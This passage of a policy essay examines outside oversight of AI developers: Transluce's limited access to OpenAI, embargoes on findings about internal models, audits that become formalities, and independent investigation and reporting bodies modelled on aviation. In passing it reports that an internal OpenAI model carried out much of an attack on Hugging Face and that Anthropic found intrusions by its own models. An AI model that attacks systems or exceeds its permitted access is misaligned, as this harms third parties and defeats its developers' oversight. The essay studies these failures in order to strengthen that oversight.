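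Outside assessors' access to OpenAI is considerably limited. Sam Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to that. Transluce has six weeks to examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests, and OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

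The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. An internal model carried out much of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behavior in another internal model, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, which is a safeguard if the committee is willing to act on them.

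OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but it could delay publication of a finding about how a model behaves until after a release.

These arrangements weaken structural secrecy but do much less to reduce production pressure, because the developers still decide whether to release a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programs may achieve little if their findings have little influence on those decisions. A developer could give the findings more influence by agreeing in advance that certain ones will delay a release until someone outside the product team has responded to them.

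### Rules that are wrong, empty or one-sided

Fixing criteria in advance can commit a developer to a mistake. Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because such tests might miss new dangers or stop a model that was far from a threshold. It also found that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

A developer can keep the benefit of fixed criteria by revising them only between releases. If it finds during a release that a test is badly designed, it can run a better one, but it should publish both results and have someone outside the release team choose between them. This would sometimes delay a safe model, but it would prevent the developer from finding fault with tests only when its models fail them.

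Procedures can also become routine. NASA reviewed every shuttle launch at four levels, and the reviewers still approved Challenger. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its policy, but the review focuses on procedural compliance rather than results, so a company could follow every procedure, make the wrong decision and still pass.

Outside examiners can't fully solve this yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that people are discussing auditing before the science can support it, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An examiner can therefore check whether a log entry has an owner much more easily than whether the owner's explanation is right. Cotra proposes making the evidence public so that other researchers can debate it and standards can develop.

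A company can test whether its procedures work. It could plant a fake anomaly in a test, without warning the staff on call, and measure how long a report of it takes to reach someone with the power to stop the run. It could also count how often reviews change decisions. If the safety officer has approved 40 releases in a row without asking for any changes, the board should find out whether the releases were unusually well prepared or the reviews have become a formality.

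The objection that one company's restraint may not bind its rivals is stronger against a long pause than against these measures. Writing down a pass mark, answering a dissenter or asking a second person to approve a restart takes hours or days. Stopping a release sets a company back further, so a company under pressure may first give up the authority to stop releases, while keeping the other measures for show.

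That is one reason to want oversight that no single developer can abandon. Barkett and colleagues recommend outside evaluators who do not depend on a developer for access or money. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI but still depends on its cooperation for access. Anthropic likewise writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers.

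Barkett and colleagues take two models from aviation. The first, the US National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents independently of the industry and its regulator, and publishes its findings in full. An equivalent for AI could have examined how OpenAI responded to the events of May 2026, which its agreement with outside investigators excluded. The second, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, lets people report problems anonymously and without blame. A similar system for AI could warn every developer about a new kind of misbehavior while it was still a minor anomaly at one of them. Anthropic found intrusions by its own models only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.
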